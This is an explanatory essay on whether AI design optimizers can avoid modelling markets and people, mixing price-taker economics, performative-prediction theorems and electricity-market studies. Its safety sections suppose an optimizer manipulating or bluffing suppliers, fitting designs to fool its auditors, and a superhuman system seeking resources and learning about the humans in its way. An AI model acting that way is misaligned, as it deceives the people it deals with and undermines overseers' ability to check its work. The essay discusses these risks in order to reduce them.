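# Keeping design optimizers from needing market models: fixed quotes, scale caps, splitting and human purchasing

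## Design optimizers, prices and the case for not modelling people

A design optimizer searches for the design that scores best on a stated objective. Here the objective is the finished product's value to its owner minus the cost of its materials and parts, which the optimizer calculates from a table of prices. The table can stay fixed during the search if the optimizer buys little. If it buys enough to push prices up, the table is wrong and the best design depends on how suppliers and rival buyers will react, so the engineering problem becomes partly a problem of predicting people.

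Some AI safety researchers want capable systems that know as little about people as possible, so they care whether a design optimizer can do its job without modelling the market it buys from. Four arrangements might allow this: fixed price quotes, caps on scale, splitting the work among many small optimizers, and leaving the purchasing to humans.

### A cooling system and its price list

Servers in data centres can be cooled with liquid cooling plates, which are metal plates with channels for a coolant. A designer has to choose the metal, the coolant and the shape of the channels. *Convective Heat Transfer Optimization for Liquid Cooling Plates Driven by Field Synergy* (2026) lists copper and aluminium alloys as possible metals, and water or glycol solutions as possible coolants. Copper conducts heat better but costs more, so the designer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the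 money.

*Liquid nitrogen pre-cooling system for ELT instruments utilizing additively manufactured heat exchangers* (2026) compares two 3D-printed heat exchangers for telescope instruments with a baseline unit. The copper one cost 57% more than the baseline, cut cool-down time by about 40% and used 35% less liquid nitrogen. The aluminium-alloy one cost 15.5% less than the baseline. If the baseline costs 100, the copper unit costs 157 and the aluminium unit 84.5. An optimizer should pick copper if its performance is worth at least 72.5 more to the owner than the aluminium unit's, and aluminium otherwise.

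Real systems do this over far larger sets of options. Padhy, Suresh and Chandrasekhar (2025), in *TOMATOES*, built an optimizer that chooses both the materials and the layout for devices that store heat in a melting material threaded with metal. Its database gives the conductivity, heat capacity and density of every candidate material, and the cost per unit of mass of the metals. A neural network turns this list into a continuous space, so that the search can move smoothly from one material towards another, and a physics simulation calculates how much energy each design releases in a given time. The optimizer maximizes that energy under a limit on the cost of the metal. A spending limit is not quite the same as subtracting the cost, but the price still enters as a number. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes the core of automated design engineering in general as the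 same loop of formulating a candidate, simulating it, scoring it and repeating.

The optimization loop doesn't need to know who sells copper, even though people set the price it uses. The telescope engineers suspected that their copper unit was expensive partly because pure copper powder was a new product for its supplier, while the aluminium alloy was an established one. The optimizer can ignore that explanation as long as the 57% figure doesn't change.

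### Price takers and price makers

A price taker is a buyer whose purchases do not noticeably change the price, or who decides as if they did not. A price maker moves the price and takes that into account. The difference shows in the supply curve, which gives the price sellers require at each quantity bought. In Margo Bergman's textbook chapter *Price-Setting Buyers* (2020), the curve is horizontal for a price taker, who can buy any amount at the going price. It rises for a price maker, who must offer more for every unit in order to buy more units. The extreme case is a mine that is the only employer in an isolated town. Pure cases are rare, but Bergman counts any buyer with a rising supply curve as having some power over the price, and mentions armed forces and major retailers.

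The definition of a price taker joins two conditions with an "or", and the difference between them matters here. One is that the price does not depend on how much the buyer buys, which is a fact about a market or a contract. The other is that the buyer decides as if this were so, which is a fact about the buyer's decision rule and can hold even where the price does depend on quantity. Having no model of the people behind the price is separate from both, because it concerns what the buyer knows or what a piece of software contains.

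Modelling how an order affects prices is different from modelling the sellers as people. A customer buying one tin of paint faces a fixed price and may know the shopkeeper's whole family. If a huge manufacturer's software multiplies last month's copper price by next year's requirement, the calculation ignores the order's effect on the price, and the manufacturer will pay more than it expected. A program might also use a rising supply curve, fitted to old sales figures, and contain nothing about the sellers as people.

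The safety argument ultimately depends on whether the system models people. A fixed price and a decision rule that ignores the buyer's own effect on prices both help by removing the use for such a model, but neither deletes a model that already exists. Being small doesn't remove every use for one either. A small buyer that will need copper next year can't influence what other people do, but it can still profit from guessing next year's price, which means guessing what they will do. A price that a seller has promised to honour until then removes that use too.

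### From scale to a market model

Suppose that x is a design, V(x) its value, q(x) the amount of copper it needs and p the price of copper. For a small buyer the score is

V(x) − p · q(x),

and p is a number from the table. For a buyer large enough to move the market, the score becomes

V(x) − p(q(x), r) · q(x),

where r stands for what suppliers and rival buyers do. The trouble is that r depends on q(x) as well. A large order may lead one supplier to expand production and another to hold out for more money. A rival may start stockpiling, or give up on copper and switch to aluminium. Each of these changes what the copper design costs, and any of them may change whether copper is the right choice at all. To compare two designs properly the optimizer now needs a market model: a representation of how suppliers and rival buyers will respond to what it does.

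A rising supply curve is already a market model, though a very crude one that reduces everyone's reactions to a single line. It may be enough for many purposes. But each extra unit costs a large buyer more than its price, because buying it also raises the price of all the others, so a better forecast of the reactions is worth money. The forecast improves with knowledge of particular firms, such as which supplier is short of cash or which rival tends to panic.

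Prediction is also only half of it. If the price depends on what sellers believe, then changing what they believe changes the score. A buyer can hide the size of its requirement or spread its orders over several agents. It can let it be known that it is thinking seriously about aluminium when it is not. Human purchasing managers do such things every working day and nobody regards them as a threat to civilisation. A far more capable system, with the same opportunities and a score that rises with every successful bluff, is less comfortable to contemplate. (An optimizer has a "reason" to bluff only in this sense, that bluffing raises its score.)

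This argument combines textbook economics with a concern from AI safety. It seems sound as far as it goes, but it is not based on any experiment with design optimizers. How large a purchase must be before the incentive matters is a quantitative question.

### Why leave people out?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give reasons for caution about advanced AI systems that contain models of human preferences, thinking or behaviour. One reason is manipulation. A good psychological model makes it much easier to break into secure systems, conceal activity and deceive the people in charge, because it shows what mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write. This closeness matters because bugs may leave developers with a system slightly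 different from the one they intended, and they would like all the near misses to be harmless.

Another reason not to model people is that doing so removes an independent audit. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the plans look excellent to the people who check them. If the system knows about transit and nothing about people, their approval is good evidence that the plans are excellent. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the plans may look good because the system has fitted them to its judges. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the material, so that the higher the score climbs, the less anyone can infer from it about what the student knows. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely, because developers who reject bad-looking designs and rebuild the system slowly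 select for systems whose designs get past them. But that pressure is weaker than one within the search itself.

The argument about manipulation applies to markets almost unchanged, since a model of how to get a supplier to lower its price is a model of how to influence somebody. The argument about audits applies less well, because the supplier whose reactions the optimizer predicts is usually not the engineer who checks the cooling plate, and knowing the habits of copper traders is little help in fooling a thermal engineer. Modelling suppliers can still weaken the audit if the same people negotiate and approve designs, or if knowing how people bargain also helps to get designs approved.

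*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version of this idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not thinking about anything else. Hubinger warns that a model confined to technical matters could still build another model that was not. In the limit, the best-performing systems would probably still have goals at odds with ours, so the plan depends on preventing them from ever reasoning in pursuit of such goals. Restricting a system to technical problems could also severely limit its usefulness, although Hubinger thinks that problems such as protein folding could bring economic gains large enough to make up for this.

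A design optimizer is close to being a STEM AI with a column of prices attached, and the prices reintroduce information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even apparently neutral tasks leak information about the humans who set them, and that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well. They also thought developers should decide early and deliberately whether to use human models, because human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. If a price table grows into a market model through small improvements, the optimizer ends up modelling people without anyone having decided that it should.

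The main counterargument is that a system which knows nothing about people is harder for people to supervise. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed this with Garrabrant in 2021. Developers can judge a system by its results alone, which contain little information about humans if the problem is in physics. They can also judge how the system reached its results, but the two agreed that this inevitably teaches it a good deal about the humans doing the judging. Shah still wanted developers to be able to judge the system's methods, because a system that has had feedback only on results may have learned to reason in ways nobody has examined. Shah also doubted that the system would stay ignorant of people. A somewhat superhuman STEM AI might well be safer, but a vastly superhuman one with goals would have a use for resources, and so a reason to learn about the humans in its way, which it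 could do quickly.

By then, Garrabrant had come to think that the strongest reason for excluding human models was that overseers could check the exclusion. They might learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but distinguishing acceptable thinking about people from manipulative thinking looked nearly hopeless. If that is right, a market model does harm even when the optimizer uses it innocently, because it gives the system a legitimate reason to think about people, and overseers can no longer treat all such thinking as a violation.

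The two positions disagree less about design optimizers than they seem to. Shah held that the task affects how much a system models humans more than the training method does, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Purchasing at scale is a commercial task inside an engineering one, and both positions give some support to removing it from the optimizer's task. Engineers could still supervise how the optimizer reasons about heat.

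### What if the system already knows?

An obvious objection is that a general-purpose language model has already been trained on much of the internet, including supply curves, commodity reports, negotiation manuals and many accounts of people being swindled. If a company uses such a model to design its cooling system, nobody can keep knowledge of markets out of the model, so arrangements that make that knowledge unnecessary seem to come too late.

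This is a strong objection to STEM AI. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves expected training on human text and video to produce human models far more readily than training in artificial environments. The objection is weaker against the more modest aim of removing the need for a market model. A system can know how commodity markets work without having a current, tested model of the six firms that can deliver a certain grade of copper by March. Someone has to supply the data for such a model, and it improves by being used and corrected. If the model cannot raise the score, the search does not select for it and the developers have no reason to build it.

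Drexler makes a related point about advice. An adviser rewarded for results gains by manipulating the client into following the advice, but one rewarded for how good the results would be *if* the client followed it gains nothing by manipulation, however much it knows about people. Fixing the price does something similar for a buyer, since influencing the seller is wasted effort if the seller's behaviour cannot alter the score. Drexler also holds that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task, as in machine translation, but warns that autonomous corporations using the same knowledge for unconstrained profit-seeking could create enormous risks. An optimizer that maximizes value minus cost in a market it can move is uncomfortably close to that kind of profit-seeking.

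The other reply is to use something more specialised. The heat-storage optimizer that Padhy and colleagues built works from material properties and a physics simulation, and doesn't need the internet. In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), Mateusz argues that a system for drug research can be trained without knowledge of politics or society, and cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that a narrow system can be very valuable. Part of Mateusz's case relied on the odd gaps in the abilities of early-2025 language models and no longer holds up well, but the AlphaFold example does. It is still uncertain whether specialised optimizers can keep up with general-purpose agents that read the specification, run the simulations and place the orders themselves.

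### Four ways to remove the need

With fixed price quotes, sellers commit to prices for stated quantities before the search begins, so within those limits the price does not depend on what the optimizer does. A scale cap limits the optimizer's purchases to a certain share of the market, which keeps the price nearly independent of them without requiring any commitment from sellers. Splitting divides the decisions among many small optimizers, each of which can reasonably decide as if it had no effect on the price, although together they may move it a great deal. With human purchasing, purchases can still affect the price as much as before, but people model the market, deal with the sellers, commit the money and give the optimizer a list of numbers.

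## When a purchase moves the price, and what ignoring that costs

How badly an optimizer needs a market model depends on how much the model would add to its score. An invented example helps to put a size on this. Suppose that a company buys copper for its cooling systems in standard units, and that q units are worth

V(q) = 160q − 0.1q²

to it. The first unit adds almost 160, and each further unit adds a little less because the hottest components get copper first. The marginal value, meaning what one more unit adds, is 160 − 0.2q. Sellers require a price of

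p(q) = 100 + 0.1q

on every unit, so an order for 100 units raises the price from 100 to 110. A real optimizer would choose shapes and alloys as well, but the quantity alone is enough to show what the price does.

### Three ways to choose the order

An optimizer that treats the listed copper price of 100 as fixed keeps adding copper until the marginal value falls to 100, which happens at 300 units. It calculates a gain of 9,000. But the order raises the price to 130, so the company pays 39,000 for copper worth 39,000 and gains nothing.

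Suppose instead that somebody corrects the table after each order and the optimizer searches again, until the order and the price match. This happens at 200 units, where the price and the marginal value are both 120, and the gain is 4,000. The optimizer is still a price taker, since it treats 120 as a fixed number, although 120 is now the correct price for its order.

An optimizer that has the supply curve can do better. At 200 units, one more unit costs about 140. The unit itself costs 120, and buying it raises the price of each of the other 200 by 0.1, which adds another 20. The extra unit is worth only 120, so the optimizer cuts the order to 150 units, where one more would cost 130 and be worth the same. It pays 115 a unit and gains 4,500.

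| How the optimizer treats the price | Units | Price paid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the old price of 100 | 300 | 130 | 0 |
| Re-optimizes until the price settles | 200 | 120 | 4,000 |
| Uses the supply curve | 150 | 115 | 4,500 |

The extra 500 comes from buyer power, the ability of a large buyer to get a lower price by buying less, and not from a better cooling plate. If the supply curve reflects the sellers' costs, cutting the order from 200 units to 150 lowers their profits by 875, so buyer and sellers together are 375 worse off. The buyer still keeps the extra 500, which can help it against competitors.

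### Why the loss grows with the square of scale

The same calculation works for any straight-line supply curve and marginal value. Let m be the difference between the value of the first unit and the starting price (here 60). Let b be the amount by which marginal value falls with each unit (0.2), and s the amount by which the price rises (0.1). The gain from buying q units is then

G(q) = mq − (b/2 + s)q²,

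which is a parabola with its top at q* = m/(b + 2s). An order of any other size loses the following share of the best gain:

((q − q*)/q*)².

Now let r = s/b, the slope of the supply curve divided by the slope of marginal value, ignoring the minus sign. An optimizer that trusts the old price orders m/b units, which is too many by a fraction 2r of the best order. A settled price taker orders m/(b + s), which is too many by a fraction r/(1 + r). Squaring these fractions gives

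share lost by trusting the old price = 4r²,

share lost once the price has settled = (r/(1 + r))².

In the example r is 0.5, so the losses are the whole gain and one ninth of it.

| r | Lost by trusting the old price | Lost once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 11% |
| 1 | 400% | 25% |

A loss above 100% means that the company would have done better to buy nothing.

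The ratio r grows in proportion to the size of the buyer. A company with ten identical data centres can spread its copper over ten cooling systems, so its marginal value falls a tenth as fast as that of a company with one, while the supply curve is the same for both. Take a buyer one tenth the size of the one in the example. Its marginal value is 160 − 2q and its r is 0.05. If it trusts the old price it orders 30 units, pays 103 and gains 810, when the best possible gain is about 818. Once settled, it loses less than 2. (Ten such buyers ordering at once would push the price to 130 again, which is the main difficulty with splitting decisions among small optimizers.)

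You can also estimate r without drawing any curves, by dividing the price rise caused by the old-price order by m. The large buyer's order raised the price by 30, and the expected surplus on the first unit was 60, so r was 0.5. Market share alone is not enough to estimate r, because r also depends on how quickly the buyer runs out of good uses for the copper.

The square arises because the number of excess units and the average loss on each grow together. The settled buyer in the example orders 50 units too many. It loses almost nothing on the first of these and 20 on the last, for an average of 10 and a total of 500. For a much smaller buyer, the excess is a smaller part of the order and the loss on each excess unit is also smaller. Economists call such mistakes "near rational". *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* discusses George Akerlof and Janet Yellen's definition of the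 term, in which the loss from not fully optimizing is second order in the size of the shock, meaning that it shrinks with the square. Akerlof and Yellen also showed that such small private mistakes can have first-order effects on the economy as a whole, and a buyer that loses only 1% by ignoring its price impact has still moved the price.

The difference is larger in money than in percentages, because the large buyer also has a larger gain to lose. Trusting the old price costs the small buyer 8 and the large buyer, who is ten times the size, 4,500, which is about 550 times as much. Building and updating a market model also costs money, so a growing company may not need one for a long time and then quite suddenly want one.

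The model must also be reasonably accurate. Suppose the supply curve's true slope is 0.1. The large buyer orders 200 units if it believes the slope is 0.05, and 100 if it believes the slope is 0.2. Either way it gains 4,000, the same as a settled price taker with no model.

This analysis assumes that price impact grows linearly with order size. Evidence from securities trading suggests that it often grows more like the square root of order size, which changes the formulas and matters for scale caps.

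### Wrong forecasts and separate designs

The small buyer's optimizer predicted a gain of 900, but the actual gain was 810. The forecast was 11% too high, although the order was only 1% worse than the best one. The forecast error grows in proportion to r, while the loss from a suboptimal order grows with the square of r, so an optimizer can choose a nearly optimal order even when its profit forecast is badly wrong.

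Something similar happens to optimizers that design products for sale. Shiau and Michalek (2009), in *Optimal Product Design Under Price Competition*, solved three design problems from earlier research with and without assuming that rival sellers would keep their prices fixed. One problem was to design a new pain reliever to compete with 14 others in a simulated market of 30 consumers. The design optimized for fixed prices had a predicted profit of $8.60, but it made $7.68 after the rivals adjusted their prices. Accounting for the adjustment led to a design with less aspirin and more of an aspirin substitute, which made $7.80, about 1.5% more.

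For a bathroom scale the forecast was much worse. It predicted a profit of $24.0 million, but the profit was $13.5 million after rivals reacted. Anticipating the reaction raised profit by 3.4%. About half of this advantage came from setting a better price, since it fell to 1.8% when a firm that had not anticipated the reaction kept its design but corrected its price after launch. In the third problem, an angle grinder, both methods chose the same design and price, but the price was at the demand model's upper limit, so this result is weak evidence.

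Although the new pain reliever and the new scale took roughly 15 to 23% of their markets, anticipating the market improved profits by only a few percent. These percentages are for sellers competing with other sellers, so they don't carry over to buyers of copper. Measured gains for large electricity users are a closer comparison.

The square rule assumes that the optimizer makes small adjustments along a smooth curve, but a designer often has to choose between separate options, and the loss can then be larger. Suppose the small buyer could also build an aluminium cooling plate, with a gain of 850 at a price that doesn't move. The optimizer compares 850 with the 900 it predicts for copper, picks copper and gets 810. It loses 40, nearly 5% of the best available gain, instead of 1%. If aluminium had been worth just under 900, the loss would have been about 10%. In general, choosing the wrong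 option can lose up to a share 2r of the best gain, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to scale.

Instead of building a market model, somebody could ask the sellers what 30 units would cost and compare the two designs again before committing any money.

### Re-optimizing round by round

The settled outcome of 200 units assumed that repeated searching would get there. Each new order responds to the price left by the last one, and in the example this gives

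next order = 300 − 0.5 × last order.

Starting from the old price, the optimizer orders 300 units, then 150, 225, 187.5 and so on. Each order lands on the opposite side of 200 from the last, half as far away. In general, each round multiplies the difference from the settled order by r and flips its sign, so the orders converge only if r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, the first order raises the price so far that the optimizer next buys nothing. The price then falls back to 100, and the optimizer orders 300 units again. Economists call this pattern the cobweb model, and usually illustrate it with farmers who plant according to last year's price and so produce alternating gluts and shortages.

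The optimizer's second order is 150 units, which is the optimal size, but it doesn't stay there. At the new price of 115, it calculates that a larger order would be better because it ignores how that order would change the price.

These rounds can be expensive if each one is a real purchase, since the first gains nothing, but they cost little if sellers revise provisional prices before anyone commits. It also helps if the optimizer moves only halfway from its last order to the newly calculated one, because it then converges as long as r is below 3.

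A general theorem underlies the condition. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A common response is to retrain the model repeatedly on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss.

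The copper example fits the version of the theorem in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of the field. The price corresponds to the data, so ε is the slope of the supply curve, γ is the slope of marginal value, and β is 1. The condition then becomes r < 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with almost the same algebra as the copper one. A forecaster predicts the toss of a coin whose bias depends on a visible feature, with strength μ, and on the forecast itself, with strength ε. Ignoring the forecast's influence gives a setting of μ, repeated retraining gives μ/(1 − ε), and the best setting is μ/(1 − 2ε). The corresponding copper orders are 300, 300/(1 + r) and 300/(1 + 2r). The signs differ because the forecasts reinforce themselves, whereas buying copper raises its price and so discourages buying more.

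The theorem requires a loss with a single, well-rounded minimum, which many design problems lack. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can cycle without one. The small buyer with the aluminium alternative has an r of only 0.05 and still never settles on a design. At a copper price of 103, copper looks worth 812, so the search picks aluminium. Without the copper order, the price drops to 100, copper looks worth 900, and the search picks copper again. Somebody has to stop the search and compare what the two designs would cost.

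### A bound without a supply curve

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, prove a more general result, which needs neither straight lines nor a single minimum. Their main example is a video platform that predicts what people will watch. The platform can improve its predictions by learning more about viewers as they are. It can also steer viewers towards habits that are easier to predict, if it has the power to do so. Performative power measures how far a firm can change the people it deals with:

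P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of people. For a person u, z(u) is the data about that person now, and z_f(u) is the data there would be if the firm took action f. The distance between the two can be measured in any way that suits the question, such as in hours of viewing. E is an average over chance. The formula averages the expected change over everyone in U, and the sup is the largest such average that any of the firm's available actions could produce.

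A firm can then optimize in two ways. Ex-ante optimization picks the model with the smallest loss on data collected under some earlier model, before people have responded to the new one. Ex-post optimization picks the model with the smallest loss on the data that will exist after they have responded. Writing PR for the loss after people respond, Proposition 1 states that

PR(ex-ante choice) ≤ PR(ex-post choice) + 4LP,

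where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit of distance. So the gain from steering is at most four times the loss's sensitivity times performative power.

The proof is short. No action moves the population more than P from where it is now, so the populations produced by any two actions are at most 2P apart. Comparing two choices fairly means evaluating each on the population that generated the old data instead of the one it produces. This switch changes the loss by at most 2LP for each choice, or 4LP in total.

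The result assumes that L is finite, that the old data came from a model within the firm's set of possible actions, and that P covers that whole set. It also assumes that the firm finds the true minimum on the old data, and it applies to a single firm with everything else held constant.

Hardt and colleagues compare ex-ante optimization to the behaviour of a price taker, and the later survey completes the analogy by comparing a firm with performative power to a price maker, since both can gain by changing conditions. But the theorem concerns prediction. Hardt and colleagues remark that the distinction between learning and steering also applies to other objectives, but they don't work out the case of a buyer.

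The proof doesn't require the loss to be a prediction error, so the loss can instead be the cost of copper minus its value, with the price as the data. The large buyer can order up to 300 units, which can move the price by up to 30, and each unit change in price changes the bill by at most 300. The bound on the loss from trusting the old price is therefore 4 × 300 × 30 = 36,000, while the true loss is 4,500. For the small buyer, the bound is 360 and the true loss is 8.

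So the bound is correct but very loose, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that it need not be tight. Relative to the best gain, it shrinks in proportion to r rather than r², because it also has to cover cases like the choice between copper and aluminium. For the theorem to guarantee a loss below 1%, r would have to be about 0.00125, one-fortieth of the value needed in the smooth example.

*Performative Market Making* (2025) applies these ideas directly to prices. It considers market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a security, whose strategies feed back into the security's price. Its definition of an optimal strategy covers dominant traders who account for their own effect on the price. When the feedback is zero, the strategy reduces to the standard one for a price that nobody influences.

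Outsiders can estimate performative power without understanding the market. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier measurement of search advertising to set a lower bound on the search engine's power. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, about 21% of the second position's usual rate. Similarly, an order that raised the copper price by 15 would show that the buyer can move it by at least 15. An upper bound is harder to find, because an action the buyer has not yet tried might move the price even if a hundred earlier orders did not.

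### When a small buyer still has something to gain

*The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) supports the idea that small buyers can safely ignore their effect on prices. It found that a consumer can generally gain something by misstating how much it wants to buy at each price. But the possible gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, either by adding copies of the existing ones or, more generally, if the economy approaches one where prices respond continuously to changes in demand. If a slight change in demand can make the price jump, a small buyer may still be able to move it.

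Negotiation, as well as quantity, can move a price. If the large buyer knew the supply curve and could negotiate a starting price of 95 instead of 100, its best gain would rise from 4,500 to about 5,280. That increase is more than the supply curve was worth to the settled price taker before the discount. The same discount would raise the small buyer's best gain from 818 to about 960. Both gains rise by 17%, because the value of a discount, as a share of the gain, does not depend on the buyer's size.

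Smaller buyers are usually less able to get the discount. A small buyer facing posted prices in a busy market has almost no way to get it, and a market model would earn that buyer very little. But a small buyer haggling with a single supplier may have much more influence over the price, and a good model of that supplier could then be worth far more than the 1% the buyer loses by ignoring the supply curve. The definition of performative power allows for this because it covers every action open to the firm. P can be tiny when the optimizer can only place an order and much larger when it can also send emails.

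## What large electricity users gain by anticipating prices

The copper buyer was hypothetical, but researchers have compared price takers and price makers in detailed simulations of electricity markets. A company with several data centres is the electricity user most like a design optimizer. It has a fixed amount of computing to do and can move it between places or hours to cut its power bill.

In a wholesale electricity market, generators offer power at stated prices, and a market operator runs a program that finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. The price at each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) there, and every buyer there pays that price for all the electricity it uses. The price rises in steps because once a cheap generator is at full capacity, the next MWh must come from a more expensive one.

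A two-level model puts the operator's program inside the user's optimization. The user chooses its load on the upper level to minimize its bill, and the program calculates the resulting prices on the lower level. Because the program is linear, the modeller can replace it with a set of equations that only its solution satisfies, and then search over loads and prices together. A price taker treats prices as fixed, so it needs only the upper level.

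### Moving load to bring a price down

Brenner, Roald and Amin (2025), in *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting*, give a small example with two unconnected zones. Each has 800 MWh of ordinary demand, and a data-centre company has another 400 MWh in zone A that it can move. Zone A has 1,000 MWh of free power and another 200 MWh at $25 per MWh. All of zone B's power costs $40 per MWh.

A price taker compares $25 with $40 per MWh, keeps its whole load in zone A and pays $10,000. A price maker moves half its load to zone B, even though power costs more there. The operator then no longer needs the $25 generator, so the price in A falls to zero. The company pays only for its 200 MWh in B, which cost $8,000, a fifth less than the price taker's bill.

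The system now spends $3,000 more, because 200 MWh that used to be generated at $25 per MWh now cost $40 per MWh. Ordinary consumers in A save $20,000, since they also pay the new price of zero, and generators lose $25,000. The company's $2,000 is a private gain, meaning it goes to the one who makes the decision. The social gain, which adds up everyone's gains and losses, is minus $3,000.

A power line between the zones may not help. In a second example with more generators, the company saves $5,000 on a $24,000 bill without a line, and total cost rises by $2,000. With a 100-megawatt line, the company moves another 100 megawatts of demand to B, which cancels the line's benefit. It saves only $500, while total cost is $3,000 higher than if it had not moved any demand. With a 200-megawatt line, moving demand no longer saves the company money.

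### A year on a larger network

These examples were built to show that the problem can occur. *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (Brenner, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the problem matters over a year, using a synthetic test network with 73 connection points. One company owns four 250-megawatt loads that together use about 20% of the network's electricity. It can shift up to half of each site's load to the other sites within the same hour.

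The abstract calls the comparison a price-taking benchmark, but it is modeled as a central planner who chooses the shift with the lowest total generating cost. This is a reasonable substitute, and *Impact of Bidding and Dispatch Models over Energy Storage Utilization* (2022) makes the same point about batteries. If the price is fixed, the most profitable schedule also minimizes system cost. The planner corresponds to the copper buyer that re-optimized until the price settled and ordered 200 units, the quantity that gave buyer and sellers their largest joint gain. A company that sent its work wherever power was cheap yesterday could do considerably worse than this benchmark.

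| Change from no shifting, $ million a year | Company minimizes its own bill | Planner minimizes total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company's power bill | −30.6 | −23.1 |
| Other consumers' bills | −23.0 | −3.4 |
| Generators' profits | −20.1 | +5.6 |
| Cost of running the system | −4.2 | −4.7 |

The company saves 12.6% of a $242.9 million bill by anticipating prices, compared with 9.5% under the planner. The difference is $7.5 million, or 3.1% of the bill. If the company can shift only a quarter of its load, the difference falls to 1.4%.

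The $7.5 million comes from generators, which are $25.7 million worse off. Most of that money goes to other consumers, because they pay the lower prices too. None of the gain comes from running the grid better, since the grid costs $0.5 million more to run than under the planner. (The figures don't quite balance because the operator's income from congested lines also changes.) A company that agreed to act as a price taker would give up money that comes mostly from its suppliers, but other buyers would lose the benefit of lower prices.

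The average loss is small, but in 10.7% of hours the company's shift makes the system more expensive to run than if it had shifted nothing. When a quarter of the load is shiftable, this happens in 4.6% of hours. In a three-zone example, the company's best shift saves it $0.07 per MWh more than the planner's would, but leaves the system's cost $3.93 per MWh higher.

Brenner and colleagues also prove that the two objectives lead to the same choice as long as no available shift changes which generators and lines set the prices. Under the loss formulas for the copper buyer, even a small price taker lost a little, because every unit moved the price slightly. Where prices move in steps, a user too small to reach the next step loses nothing by taking prices as given.

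A 20% share for one company is very large. *AI for AI* (2026), a model of the Texas market, starts from 8 gigawatts of data-centre demand and 55 gigawatts of other demand, so data centres together make up about 13%. The simulated company also knows exactly how the market will respond and has no strategic rivals. The 3.1% is therefore better read as a generous estimate for a dominant user than as a typical figure.

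### Stopping short of the next step

Companies can also move work between hours. *Market Efficiency and Capacity Investment under Flexible Price-Making Loads* (Brenner, Deka and Amin, 2026) models one company that uses about 15% of the electricity on the same test system and can shift a quarter of its load. A planner could save the system $2.7 million a year by moving this load between hours, or $0.58 million by moving it between places. The shifts that are best for the company achieve 75% and 93% of those savings, respectively. The shortfalls measure what the system loses when the company acts strategically, not what the company would lose by taking prices as given.

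Most of the loss comes from the company moving less of its electricity use into the cheapest hours than the planner would. On one simulated day, the planner moves 187.5 megawatts into those hours and the company moves only 92. Moving more would use up the cheap generator's capacity and raise the price from $24.50 to $25.04 on everything the company was already using in those hours. Compared with the planner's schedule, the company's schedule lowers its own bill by $880 and raises the system's costs by $1,180. The copper buyer held back in the same way when it cut its order from 200 units to 150.

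The value of anticipating prices varies widely by season. In August the company's shifts between hours achieve 96% of the planner's savings, but in April only 44%. Spring demand is low and renewable power is plentiful, so on some days demand in the cheapest hours is just below the point where supply moves from renewables and nuclear power to coal and the price jumps by about $15. In summer, demand is well past that point and the remaining price steps are small. A company might find a market model very useful on a few dozen days a year and have little use for it otherwise.

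On 22 days, shifting electricity use between hours left the system worse off than no shifting at all. Shifting it between places did so on 10 days.

Price takers can also do damage. In *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026) modelled data-centre operators as price takers. At fixed Texas prices, six operators cut their summer power bills by 6.8 to 20.8%, but their combined peak demand rose by 28.6%. In a separate simulation of the whole continent, schedules and prices adjusted to each other over repeated rounds. The operators shifted demand to cheap hours, which raised prices in those hours, and a Texas battery that relied on charging then lost a third of its potential weekly income.

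### Batteries and overconfident plans

Batteries are an extreme case, because a battery that trades on price differences also shrinks them. *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (2026) gives an example in which the socially best battery smooths demand completely, so the price is the same all day and the battery earns nothing. The most profitable battery does half as much smoothing. A settled price taker would behave like the first battery and give up all its profit, whereas the copper buyer gave up only a ninth of its gain because it had its own uses for the copper. Results for storage therefore probably overstate what a design optimizer would lose.

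Studies consistently find a gain, though. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Community Energy Storage Management for Welfare Optimization Using a Markov Decision Process*, compared a community battery acting as a price taker and as a price maker. The price maker earned more, and its advantage grew with the size of the battery. Wang, Dvorkin and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Local Transmission Congestion on Energy Storage Arbitrage Opportunities*, simulated a year of trading on a 24-point network and found that strategic bidding raised the battery's profit at every location with little loss to society. Much of the extra profit came from infrequent periods with large price differences. Williams and Green (2022) found a larger loss to society in some conditions. Market power among storage owners cut the gross social benefit of storage by up to 21%, with the greatest losses when there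 was a lot of storage.

A different comparison shows how wrong a price taker's forecast can be. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Price-Taker*, studied whether to add a battery to an 847-megawatt wind farm. One model assumed that the farm could sell any amount at known prices. The other simulated a market where the farm's bids affected prices and could be rejected.

| Battery | Yearly revenue forecast by price taker | Yearly revenue in simulated market |
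|---|---|---|
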